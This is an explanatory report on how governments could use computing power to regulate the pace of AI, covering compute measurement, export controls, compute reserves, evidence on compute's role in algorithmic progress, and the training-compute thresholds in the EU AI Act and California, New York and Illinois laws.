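# How governments could use computing power to speed up or slow AI: the options, their costs and the agencies they would need

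## What computing power is and why governments can regulate it

Computing power, or "compute", is the capacity of hardware to do calculations. In AI the word means large numbers of specialised chips, which companies use first to build AI models and then to run them. Governments already intervene in the supply of these chips by subsidising the factories that make them, restricting which countries may buy the best ones, and paying for computers that university researchers can use. In the autumn of 2026 the debate in Washington widened to include how fast AI should develop. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* reports that heads of AI companies said governments could help to supervise development, and that some Republicans joined Democrats in proposing to slow it down. Compute is one of the few means by which a government could control the pace of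 AI development.

The basic unit of computing is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. Total FLOP measures the size of a computing job, as kilowatt-hours measure the electricity a household uses in a month. FLOP per second measures how fast the hardware works. Regulators have used both measures, which are easy to confuse.

An AI chip is a processor built for this arithmetic and meant for data centres, which are warehouse-like buildings full of computers. The best-documented example is the H100 from the American company Nvidia, which has a peak speed of 990 trillion operations per second, though Nvidia has since released faster chips. Producing a leading model takes far more than one chip, so developers connect thousands into a cluster that works as a single machine. A cluster usually sits in one place because sending data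 between distant sites slows the work.

A training run is the computation that produces a model by processing an enormous amount of data and adjusting the model's internal settings. Inference is running the finished model to answer questions or do other work. One answer takes very little compute, but billions take a great deal. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites Google's estimate that inference took 60% of the energy the company used for machine learning from 2019 to 2021, and Amazon's estimate of 90% for its own cloud. Research compute is what a developer uses for experiments and internal AI research, rather than for final training runs or serving customers. Many chips can do all three jobs, so a rule that covers only training runs leaves a developer free to use its chips for other work, some of which also advances AI.

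### How big is a big training run?

Take a run of 10^26 FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros. The FRONTIER Act, a bill pending in the House of Representatives, would cover only developers who train models above that size, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Suppose that each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, about 40% of an H100's peak. (Chips never reach their peak for long, partly because they wait for data and for each other.) The sum is then short:

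- 10^26 FLOP ÷ 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds of work for one chip, or about 8,000 years.
- 100 days = 8.64 × 10^6 seconds.
- 2.5 × 10^11 ÷ 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 29,000 chips.

A developer can use fewer chips by running them for longer. The same run needs 58,000 chips for 50 days, or about 8,000 chips for a year. A government that limits only the size of clusters therefore slows a run down without limiting how large it may eventually become, while one that limits only the total FLOP may still let the developer finish as quickly as its budget allows.

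Sastry and colleagues use figures of eight H100 chips and 10.2 kilowatts per server. At that rate, a cluster of 29,000 H100s would fill about 3,600 servers and draw about 37 megawatts, not counting cooling, storage and networking. That is as much electricity as tens of thousands of American homes use. The largest data centres cover several football fields and cost up to several billion dollars, and their owners must secure building permits and a power supply before they can start operating.

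Renting the chips would cost about $390 million at the paper's assumed cloud price of $5.60 per chip-hour. The paper puts the compute cost of a run of this size at "no less than $100 million", but its footnote calculates that figure for a run one-fifth as large. Cloud prices have changed since 2023, so both figures show only the rough scale. No university laboratory or hobbyist operates at that scale, so governments can write rules that apply to only a few companies.

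### Four properties that make compute governable

AI also needs data, algorithms and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues argue that computing power is easier to govern than any of these because it can be detected and measured, people can be denied access to it, and few companies supply it.

The physical features described above make large data centres detectable. Satellites can photograph them, and power companies and permitting offices know about them before they open. An owner could hide a cluster underground or inside another industrial site, but at extra cost. Satellite photographs also do not show what the chips inside are doing. Most large data centres run ordinary business software, so an inspector who has found one still needs the operator's records to learn whether it is being used for AI.

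Computing power is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, by refusing access or unplugging it. A chip that is busy with one customer's work also cannot do another's at the same time. By contrast, anyone can copy a published algorithm for free, as the US government found in the 1970s when it tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method. But companies can either buy chips or rent them, so a government has to control both. American export controls barred Chinese companies from buying the best chips but did not stop them from renting the same chips in data centres elsewhere. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department did not issue an interim rule to address this until 16 November 2026.

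Compute is quantifiable because officials can count chips and look up their speed, memory and connections. They can then calculate the most computation a training run could have used from the number of chips, their speed and the number of days. They cannot measure talent this way. However, the amount of computation only measures the effort put into training, and gives at best a rough idea of what the resulting model can do.

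A few companies also dominate the supply chain. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for data-centre AI processors when Sastry and colleagues wrote. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC held about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips in 2020. TSMC depends on machines that print extremely fine patterns with ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Outside China, three American companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) dominated the market for rented compute. These shares are several years old and some will have changed, but the supply chain still seems to be concentrated. At the end of November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can track where its processors are (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). A single supplier could impose that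 condition on customers in many countries at once. Nvidia and others in an industry group had earlier called such tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

Several of the nineteen people who wrote the paper making this case for compute worked at OpenAI. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary by Heim, Anderljung and other contributors to the paper, acknowledges this and calls suspicion of bias healthy. The physical facts do not depend on who reports them, but they can change. Better methods reduce the compute that a given capability requires, and clusters will become harder to find if developers learn to split one training run across many small sites.

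### Seeing, allocating, enforcing

Sastry and colleagues describe three ways governments can use compute. The first is to see how AI is being developed and used, which they call visibility. Cloud companies might have to verify who their large customers are and report very large jobs (a know-your-customer rule, borrowed from banking), or chipmakers might register each sale. The second is to allocate compute, giving or selling more of it to some users and less to others, for example through free computer time for universities or an export ban. The third is to enforce rules made for other reasons. If a developer skips a compulsory safety audit, the regulator can order the cloud company to suspend the developer's account.

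The more ambitious ideas for enforcement would build the rules into the chips. Engineers might design chips that connect at full speed only to a fixed number of others, which would make large clusters impractical. A chip might stop working unless a regulator renewed its digital licence, or a training run might start only after several parties had signed it with cryptographic keys. The paper describes these ideas as highly speculative, and a remote off-switch would be an obvious target for hackers. For now, enforcement through compute mostly means giving companies ordinary orders.

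These uses depend on each other, because a regulator can stop a training run only if it can see the run and has the power to act.

### The five parts of a regime

Anyone designing rules for computing power has to settle what triggers them, what the government learns, what it may decide, how it enforces its decisions, and who runs the system. Two American examples differ widely on these points. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set up a reporting rule, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The licensing rules for chip sales to China, which are still in force, require sellers to get permission first.

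| Part | Executive Order 14110 | Licences for chip sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A training run above 10^26 operations (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences), or a very large cluster | The sale of a controlled chip to a Chinese buyer |
| What the government learns | Plans for the run, results of safety tests, location and size of the cluster | Who wants which chips, and how many |
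| What it may decide | Nothing about the run itself: companies had to report, without needing permission | Whether the sale may go ahead |
| How it enforces | A legal duty to report | Refusal, blacklisting, prosecution |
| Who runs it | The Commerce Department; its AI Safety Institute was to write standards for tests | The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) |

The AI Safety Institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI.

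The Commerce Department had the legal power to refuse chip exports and investigate suspected smuggling, but how its officials used that power is disputed. Lau and colleagues report that the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, according to licensing records that a House committee chairman released in November 2026. Of these, 225,000 were for Tencent and Alibaba, which are now both on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None of the approved chips had shipped by May. The department also spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that it suspected of smuggling, until Nvidia's lawyers made contact and the case moved to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure.

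### From subsidy to ban

The options can be ordered by how much they restrict the developer's decisions. A subsidy doesn't restrict them at all, since the government pays for chips, factories or computer time, or helps data centres get built sooner. Under monitoring, the developer must do some paperwork and give up some secrecy, but can still train what it likes. Under licensing, it must wait for permission. A cap bars everyone from going above a stated amount, with no exceptions to argue for. A ban sets that amount at zero for a type of model or for new data centres in a given place.

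Whether these measures speed up or slow AI depends largely on their terms and on which country is considered. A licence that the regulator must issue within thirty days unless it finds a fault would delay developers very little, and might even save them time if it replaced a patchwork of state rules. With no deadline, the same licence could work as a ban. Export controls slow the country that loses the chips and may leave more of them for buyers at home. Eastland notes that Senator Jim Banks's GAIN AI Act would have made this explicit by giving American companies first call on AI chips, but Nvidia successfully lobbied for its removal from last year's defence bill.

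The clearest case is the "compute reserve" that Sastry and colleagues discuss, in which the government would buy most or all of the leading chips at market price and then decide how quickly to release them. If it were worried about AI, it might let buyers have half of each order and hold back the rest for at least six months. Later it could speed AI up by selling the stock. Chipmakers would keep building factories because they would still receive the full price. A simple annual limit on chip production would be less flexible, because it would raise prices and discourage investment, so lifting it might not produce any more chips for several years. The reserve also has serious problems. It needs a great deal of public money up front, its stock loses value as newer chips appear, and it gives a few officials power over the pace of a whole industry.

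### The US position in December 2026

No federal statute appears to limit how much compute an American company may buy or use at home. The accord that President Trump and the heads of the large AI companies signed in September is voluntary, and the three chip bills that congressional leaders have cleared for the annual defence package concern sales to China and other foreign countries, according to Eastland. The elections of 3 November may change domestic policy, though probably not quickly. Democrats won majorities of at least 259–173 in the House and 56–44 in the Senate, by the count of Lau and colleagues, and take control in January 2027. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* expects hearings and demands for documents first, then a push for safety standards, independent audits and compulsory incident reports, and perhaps higher taxes on data centres. Members of Congress have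 also proposed bills to pause or cap AI development, but WPXI found no consensus on what could pass. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, four more than the Democrats have, and Trump can veto any that pass. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. Analysts still expect robust capital spending on AI in 2027, according to Revell's *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (2026). The states may well act sooner, because Democrats will hold 30 governorships and many of their candidates campaigned on data centres.

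## How strongly AI progress depends on computing power

Restricting chips slows AI only to the extent that AI progress depends on computing power. Developers use it to improve AI through larger training runs, more experiments and more inference.

With more computing power, developers can train bigger models on more data, and such models do better on most tasks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about 5x a year. If that continued, the largest runs would use roughly 3,000 times today's amount by 2030.

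AI research takes compute because researchers have to test their ideas, and small tests can mislead them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale. How much faster research goes with more compute is mostly guesswork. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical model of agreements to restrain AI, assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of research, but nobody measured this. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that the extent to which a lack of compute holds back frontier research "is not publicly established".

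Developers can use inference, which means running a finished model, to advance AI. They can let the model work longer on each problem, have it write training data for its successor, or set thousands of copies to work on AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats training, experimental and inference compute as separate inputs, and a shortage of any one could hold up progress.

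### Getting more from the same chips

Developers also improve their methods. A new method that halves the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has the same effect as doubling the size of the cluster. Researchers multiply the amount of computing power by algorithmic efficiency and call the result "effective compute". Efficiency gains are the main reason to doubt that a government can stop AI progress by freezing the supply of chips. They also allow increasingly capable models to fall below any fixed compute threshold.

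Estimates of the speed of these gains vary widely. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3x to 60x a year. The low figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a statistical model to hundreds of past systems. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites two similar estimates, including a guess of about 4x from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The main method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives 6x. The same paper also compares individual models, a cruder method that it calls quite unreliable, and gets results from 2x to 400x with a median of about 10x. The Epoch AI essay, whose writer also worked on the 3x estimate, now guesses 10x, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2x and 50x, and says that this guess could easily change.

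The estimates vary partly because data is scarce. Companies often keep their training compute secret, so researchers have to estimate trends from a handful of models. Epoch AI illustrates how this can give absurd results. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating that monthly gain over a year would imply a 240-million-fold improvement in efficiency. More elaborate statistics require their own assumptions, such as that every company has equally good methods on any given date. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could have made the 3x study's growth rate as much as nine times too high.

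The studies also count different things. Ho and colleagues covered only pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a mass of text, while others include some of the refinement that follows. Developers can also train a small model on the output of a larger one, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early case that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of the larger model's capability with 3% of the compute. The usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, so it shows a huge efficiency gain that only developers with access to a larger model can get.

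Better data may explain much of the rest, as Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Patel and Han tested the idea at small scale in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They compared newer model designs with older ones, and newer text datasets with the web pages used to train GPT-2 in 2019. The data seemed to matter more, but they call the claim that data engineering explains most progress between 2019 and 2024 a "naive interpretation" of their results. Epoch AI notes that capabilities rose over the past year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely cause. If Millidge is right, developers could still improve their models a good deal under a freeze on training hardware.

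### What a freeze would do to the pace

If hardware grows 5x a year and efficiency grows 3x, effective compute grows 15x a year. If the government then freezes hardware but efficiency keeps growing at the same rate, effective compute still grows 3x a year.

It would be wrong to conclude that AI now moves at a fifth of its old speed. Capability tends to rise by similar steps each time effective compute multiplies by the same factor, so the right comparison is between logarithms:

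- Before the freeze: ln 15 = 2.71.
- Hardware frozen, efficiency still growing 3x: ln 3 = 1.10, or 41% of the earlier pace.
- Hardware frozen and efficiency growing at half its logarithmic rate (about 1.7x a year): 0.55, or 20%.

If hardware were frozen for three years and AI progress continued at 41% of its earlier pace, those three years would bring about as much progress as fifteen months did before. This result depends heavily on the efficiency estimate, as repeating the calculation with other values shows.

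| Efficiency gain per year | Pace if only hardware stops | Pace if efficiency gains also halve |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1x | 32% | 16% |
| 3x | 41% | 20% |
| 10x | 59% | 29% |
| 60x | 72% | 36% |

A complete freeze on hardware growth, which is more drastic than most proposals, might let AI progress continue at anywhere from a sixth to nearly three-quarters of its current pace. Much of that range comes from uncertainty about how fast efficiency improves, and the rest from uncertainty about whether researchers could keep improving it without more compute.

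### How much compute do new methods need?

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3, and worked out from the original papers how much computing power each took to develop. He recorded the total FLOP of the experiments separately from the speed of the hardware, because the two can differ widely. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no total computation. One of these, a technique for spreading training over many chips, still required hardware equivalent to nearly 500 H100s, because it couldn't be tested on a desktop.

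Barnett then asked which innovations would have been possible under a cap on the total FLOP a researcher may use, and which under a cap on the speed of the hardware a researcher may own. He set the first cap at around 10^21 FLOP, the compute used to train GPT-2, and the second at the speed of eight H100s. About half of the innovations fit under each cap. The Transformer, the 2017 design on which today's language models are based, fits easily. Its inventors' experiments took 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which a single H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could perform in a little over a day.

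Although Barnett thinks it is worth giving up some speed for safety, he concludes from this that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Researchers under a cap would also save computing power by running smaller tests and dropping weak ideas sooner. A hardware cap is looser still for researchers willing to wait, because eight H100s can perform 10^21 FLOP in under four days and could perform about a hundred times as much in a year. Barnett thinks caps would need to work alongside other measures, such as legal restrictions.

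Barnett's figures probably understate the compute involved. Papers report the experiments that worked and leave out the failures. Many innovations also needed larger follow-up tests before anyone would risk a big training run on them, and closed companies such as OpenAI do not publish their methods. The FLOP needed for a typical innovation is also growing about 2.5x a year. On that trend, the median for 2028 would be 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and Barnett accepts that caps at those levels may slow progress. Those caps would still be 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train leading models in 2025.

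The bigger problem is that counting innovations treats them all as equally useful.

### Gains that appear only at scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to measure how much compute each innovation saved. They trained small language models, removed one improvement at a time and recorded how much more compute the model needed to perform as well as before. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. All of them together, including the move from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, increased compute efficiency only 7.9x, whereas Ho and colleagues had estimated a total gain of 22,000x from 2012 to 2023.

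Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the difference to scale. When they trained LSTMs and Transformers at a series of sizes, the Transformer's advantage grew with compute, from about 8x at one level of performance to 29x at a higher one. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2023, they estimate that switching from LSTMs to an early form of Transformer gives a 352x gain. A better balance between model size and data, known as Chinchilla scaling, multiplies that gain by 3.7, and everything else they studied multiplies it by another 2.6. The total is about 3,360x, or 2.1x a year. The two improvements that depend on scale, the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling, account for 88% of the total when measured in logarithms.

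This changes what Barnett's catalogue implies about the effects of a cap. A FLOP cap at GPT-2's level would have allowed the invention of the Transformer but ruled out the original Chinchilla experiments, which took 10^23 FLOP. A cap on training runs would also have denied developers most of the Transformer's benefit, which grows with the size of the run, and researchers might not have noticed how good it was. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, "may substantially slow AI algorithmic progress". This favours the right-hand column of the worked example.

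The evidence is thin, however. Their largest models had about 29 million parameters (the adjustable settings inside a model), and the LSTM comparison extrapolates roughly five orders of magnitude beyond anything they trained. They did not run experiments on data, and they left out the newer training methods behind reasoning models. Ho and colleagues had looked in their own historical data for gains that grow with scale and judged those gains negligible. Someone needs to repeat the experiment with far more compute, which may be difficult outside a large company.

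### Task length when compute growth slows

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) relates compute directly to what AI systems can do. It measures capability using the "time horizon", a metric published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model has a time horizon of one hour if it succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months, while compute also grew exponentially.

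Their argument has three steps. First, the time horizon depends on effective compute. Tests on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share methods but differ in size, suggest that ten times the compute makes the horizon nearly three times as long. Second, efficiency comes from experiments, and because ideas get harder to find, it keeps growing at a steady rate only if experimental compute grows too. Third, halving growth in both kinds of compute therefore halves growth in the time horizon. Allowing for the contribution of human researchers reduces the loss only slightly, to about 45%. Because the formula is linear, stopping compute growth entirely would reduce the horizon's growth by about 90%. Once the earlier momentum had faded, this would leave roughly a tenth of the old pace, far below the 41% in the simple example.

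Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, AI that can complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after compute growth slows.

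These delays rest on the assumption that compute, rather than the supply of good researchers, limits the search for better methods. If AI systems took over the research and needed little extra compute, the forecast would fail. Recent data are already hard to reconcile with it. METR's 2026 figures put the doubling time of AI time horizons at four to seven months, and if Epoch AI is right that training compute has grown little over the past year, a proportional link between compute and progress needs another explanation, such as a surge in experiments. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses METR's data, which cover 228 software tasks, and asks whether researchers could devise a better estimate. Software tasks probably do not represent every kind of work.

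### Can research labour replace compute?

If extra researchers, human or artificial, can make up for missing chips, a cap on research compute will achieve little. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with a standard tool from economics, a production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

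Here F is research effort, K is research compute, L is labour and γ is the weight on compute. The effect of adding labour depends on σ, which measures how easily one input replaces the other. If σ is below 1, a fixed amount of compute limits how far extra labour can raise research effort. For example, if both inputs have equal weight, compute is fixed and labour rises 100-fold, research effort rises about 30-fold when σ is 2 but only about twofold when σ is 0.5. In the second case, no amount of further labour would raise it beyond double.

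Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over those years, and the companies used far more of it per employee. A simple reading is that they were substituting compute for labour, which gives a σ of 2.58. But leading models also grew, so a realistic experiment needed more compute. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments near the size of a leading model instead of raw compute, the price of each experiment had risen faster than wages, and σ was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all.

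Neither estimate is very reliable. There are only 27 observations, and the companies do not publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute. They admit that this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, across the dividing line, when they calculated compute prices differently.

How strongly progress depends on computing power matters more as AI systems do more of the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, modelled whether AI could keep accelerating its own development if the stock of chips and the number of human researchers stayed fixed. This would require AI to take over a growing share of research tasks and get more research out of each chip. The acceleration continued in 49% of his simulations. The speed of efficiency gains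 accounted for 45% of the uncertainty, more than all his other inputs combined. But he counts only the compute that runs automated researchers and leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so a freeze that covered all three could stall the acceleration more often than his figure implies.

Cunningham and colleagues are more doubtful that acceleration can sustain itself yet. They calculate that it would if each one-point rise on Epoch AI's capability index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the gain per point at 9% since coding agents arrived, though it has been increasing. A cap on computing power may therefore slow AI more now than it would after research is largely automated.

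### What Chinese developers show

Chinese companies have worked under American chip controls since 2022, so their progress is the closest thing to a real test of how much AI depends on computing power. In early 2025 DeepSeek came close to matching OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model only months old, with less training compute. This is the best-known result, and it seems to support those who doubt that compute matters so much. Barnett argues that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because those countries already have enough hardware for the experiments it requires.

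However, one would expect a short lag even if compute mattered a great deal. Suppose a Chinese developer has a tenth of an American rival's compute, uses equally good methods and grows at the same rate. With effective compute growing 15x a year, it would trail by only about ten months. If its hardware stopped growing while the rival's continued, the gap would widen every year. The DeepSeek episode came too early to show whether the gap has widened in this way as American clusters have expanded.

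DeepSeek also had a substantial supply of chips. Barnett catalogued 17 innovations in its V3 model, of which DeepSeek developed five. Four of those five took roughly 10^23 FLOP each, which 1,000 H100s could perform in about three days. The eight H100s that his hardware cap would allow would need about a year. Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips abroad, so the controls never stopped them from getting more computing power.

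DeepSeek could also learn from developers ahead of it. Epoch AI finds DeepSeek's rapid progress less mysterious if efficiency improves severalfold each year, especially if the company distilled a good deal from stronger models. Published research and knowing that a reasoning model works would also have helped. A limit on the leading American developers would slow the supply of models and ideas to copy. DeepSeek's success is therefore better evidence that a follower can catch up cheaply than that the leaders could keep advancing without more compute.

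## What amount of compute should trigger a rule

A rule that covered every AI model would burden thousands of small developers whose models pose little danger. Legislators have therefore mostly limited their rules for advanced AI to models trained with more than a stated number of floating-point operations (FLOP). That threshold goes out of date as methods improve.

### Why regulators start with training compute

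The main attraction of a compute threshold is that it can be applied before a model exists to be tested, because the developer can estimate the size of the training run in advance. A common rule of thumb allows six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Developers already do this calculation to plan their budgets. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) adds that a cloud company can check the total without seeing the developer's code or data.

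A compute threshold also spares small developers, because large runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs $7 million and 10^26 FLOP costs $70 million, assuming a rental price of $1.80 per chip-hour, which they call optimistic. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects only a few companies to train leading models, each once or twice a year, so compliance would be a small part of their spending.

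The thresholds have little scientific basis. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), no model on the market had reached 10^26 FLOP when President Biden's order adopted that figure in 2023. The order targeted future models whose abilities nobody could predict. The EU chose 10^25, which OpenAI's GPT-4 had already passed.

### The thresholds in law

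| Law | Threshold | Company test | Main duties | Developers covered now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, keep the model secure | A wider group than under the state laws |
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | 10^26; 10^23 for biological models | None | Report to the government | None |
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | Publish a safety framework and model reports, report incidents | About five to eight companies |
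| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Similar to California's | None yet; probably much the same companies |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027, with most duties from 2028 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | Similar to California's, plus a yearly independent audit | None yet; probably much the same companies |

The EU presumes that a model above its threshold poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may then argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, using criteria such as how many users it has.

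California places more duties on larger companies. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), every developer above the 10^26 compute threshold must publish a report on each model and tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state a risk summary every three months. The fines, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to these large developers, so smaller companies above the threshold have little to fear if they ignore their duties.

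Illinois allows 72 hours to report most incidents and sets fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Its largest addition is audits, which California's legislators had planned to require from 2030 but dropped to win over opponents, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before training a model, so they slow AI only through the time and money that compliance takes. They also cover developers based elsewhere. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* notes that each state law applies to any developer whose models people in that state can use.

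The count of five to eight companies is a rough estimate from Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. Brookings also stated that no model had reached 10^26, although xAI's Grok 3 had done so in February 2025. Mondaq still counted only a handful of such models in July 2026, but the Center for Data Innovation cites Epoch AI projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 81 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, and 165 above the EU's threshold of 10^25. The number of companies will grow more slowly, because each may train several models.

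### What goes into the count

Pre-training used to account for nearly all the compute needed to develop a model, and in 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended that regulators count only pre-training compute. Refining a model after pre-training typically used about 1% as much, and outside companies refined the same model so often that measuring the compute again each time would have been impractical.

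That advice is now out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes the growing importance of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results. Suppose a developer spends 7 × 10^25 FLOP on pre-training and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. California counts both, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains, so the total of 1.1 × 10^26 crosses the state's threshold. A rule with the same threshold that counted only pre-training would not cover the model. An explanatory passage in the EU Act also counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data.

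Distillation is harder to deal with, because the small "student" model can be nearly as capable as its "teacher" and still fall below the threshold. Counting synthetic data would add the compute used to produce the teacher's answers, but it is unclear whether it would add the much larger amount used to train the teacher. New York's law explicitly covered distilled models until amendments in March 2026 replaced that clause with California's language. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out that distillation may not keep a model outside the EU's rules, because regulators there can also classify a model by its benchmark results.

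Developers can also start from someone else's model. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, notes that companies often release models between stages of training, so a second developer may continue the work without either company knowing the total compute used. It can also be unclear how to count compute for a "mixture of experts" model, which sends each question to only some of its parts. Hooker would count the training of every part, not only the parts in use. She also found a gap in the 2023 order's lower threshold for biological models. The threshold applied only if biological sequences made up most of the training data, so a developer who kept them just under half could use a thousand times more compute before having to report.

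The largest omission is inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing regime ties a duty to it. Yet Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training, some of which rely on extra inference, can raise performance as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute. By those estimates, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP could perform like one trained with 10^26 to 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

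If the total included inference, a model's coverage would depend partly on how people use it, as Toby Ord argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). The same model could be exempt when it answers short questions and covered when a customer runs it for a week. Ord also thinks the gains from extra inference have limits, and that a model at GPT-4's level might waste most of the extra compute if given 100,000 times as much. A regulator could therefore set a lower training threshold to allow for heavy inference, without metering every use.

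### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

On current estimates, better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If that factor is g, the compute needed falls tenfold in ln 10 ÷ ln g years. The table applies this formula to a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today.

| Efficiency gain per year | Time for a tenfold fall | FLOP needed after one year | FLOP needed after three years |
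|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 2.1 years | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6x | 1.3 years | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 60x | 0.6 years | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^20 |

The last figure is less than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, so a rate of 60x seems unlikely to last for three years. Some gains also depend on scale and would shrink as training runs got smaller. But even at 3x, a fixed threshold soon becomes outdated. Suppose a state chooses 10^26 because it considers today's models of that size dangerous. Within a year, a developer could build an equally capable model with a third of the compute, and the rule would not apply to it. The threshold would also cover more and more models that had become ordinary.

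Revising the threshold helps if officials do it often enough. If efficiency grows 3x a year, they would have to divide the threshold by three every year to keep tracking the same capability. Just before each revision, a developer could still reach that capability with a third of the threshold compute and avoid the rule, or with a sixth if efficiency grew 6x. Officials could close that gap by setting each year's threshold at the level they expect to need by the end of the year, but the rule would then cover some weaker models until that point.

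The European Commission can change the EU threshold itself, but changing California's requires a new law. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes. If passing a new law took two years, the threshold would be nine times too high at 3x a year and 36 times too high at 6x. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists what the department must consider, including whether developers can tell that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify it.

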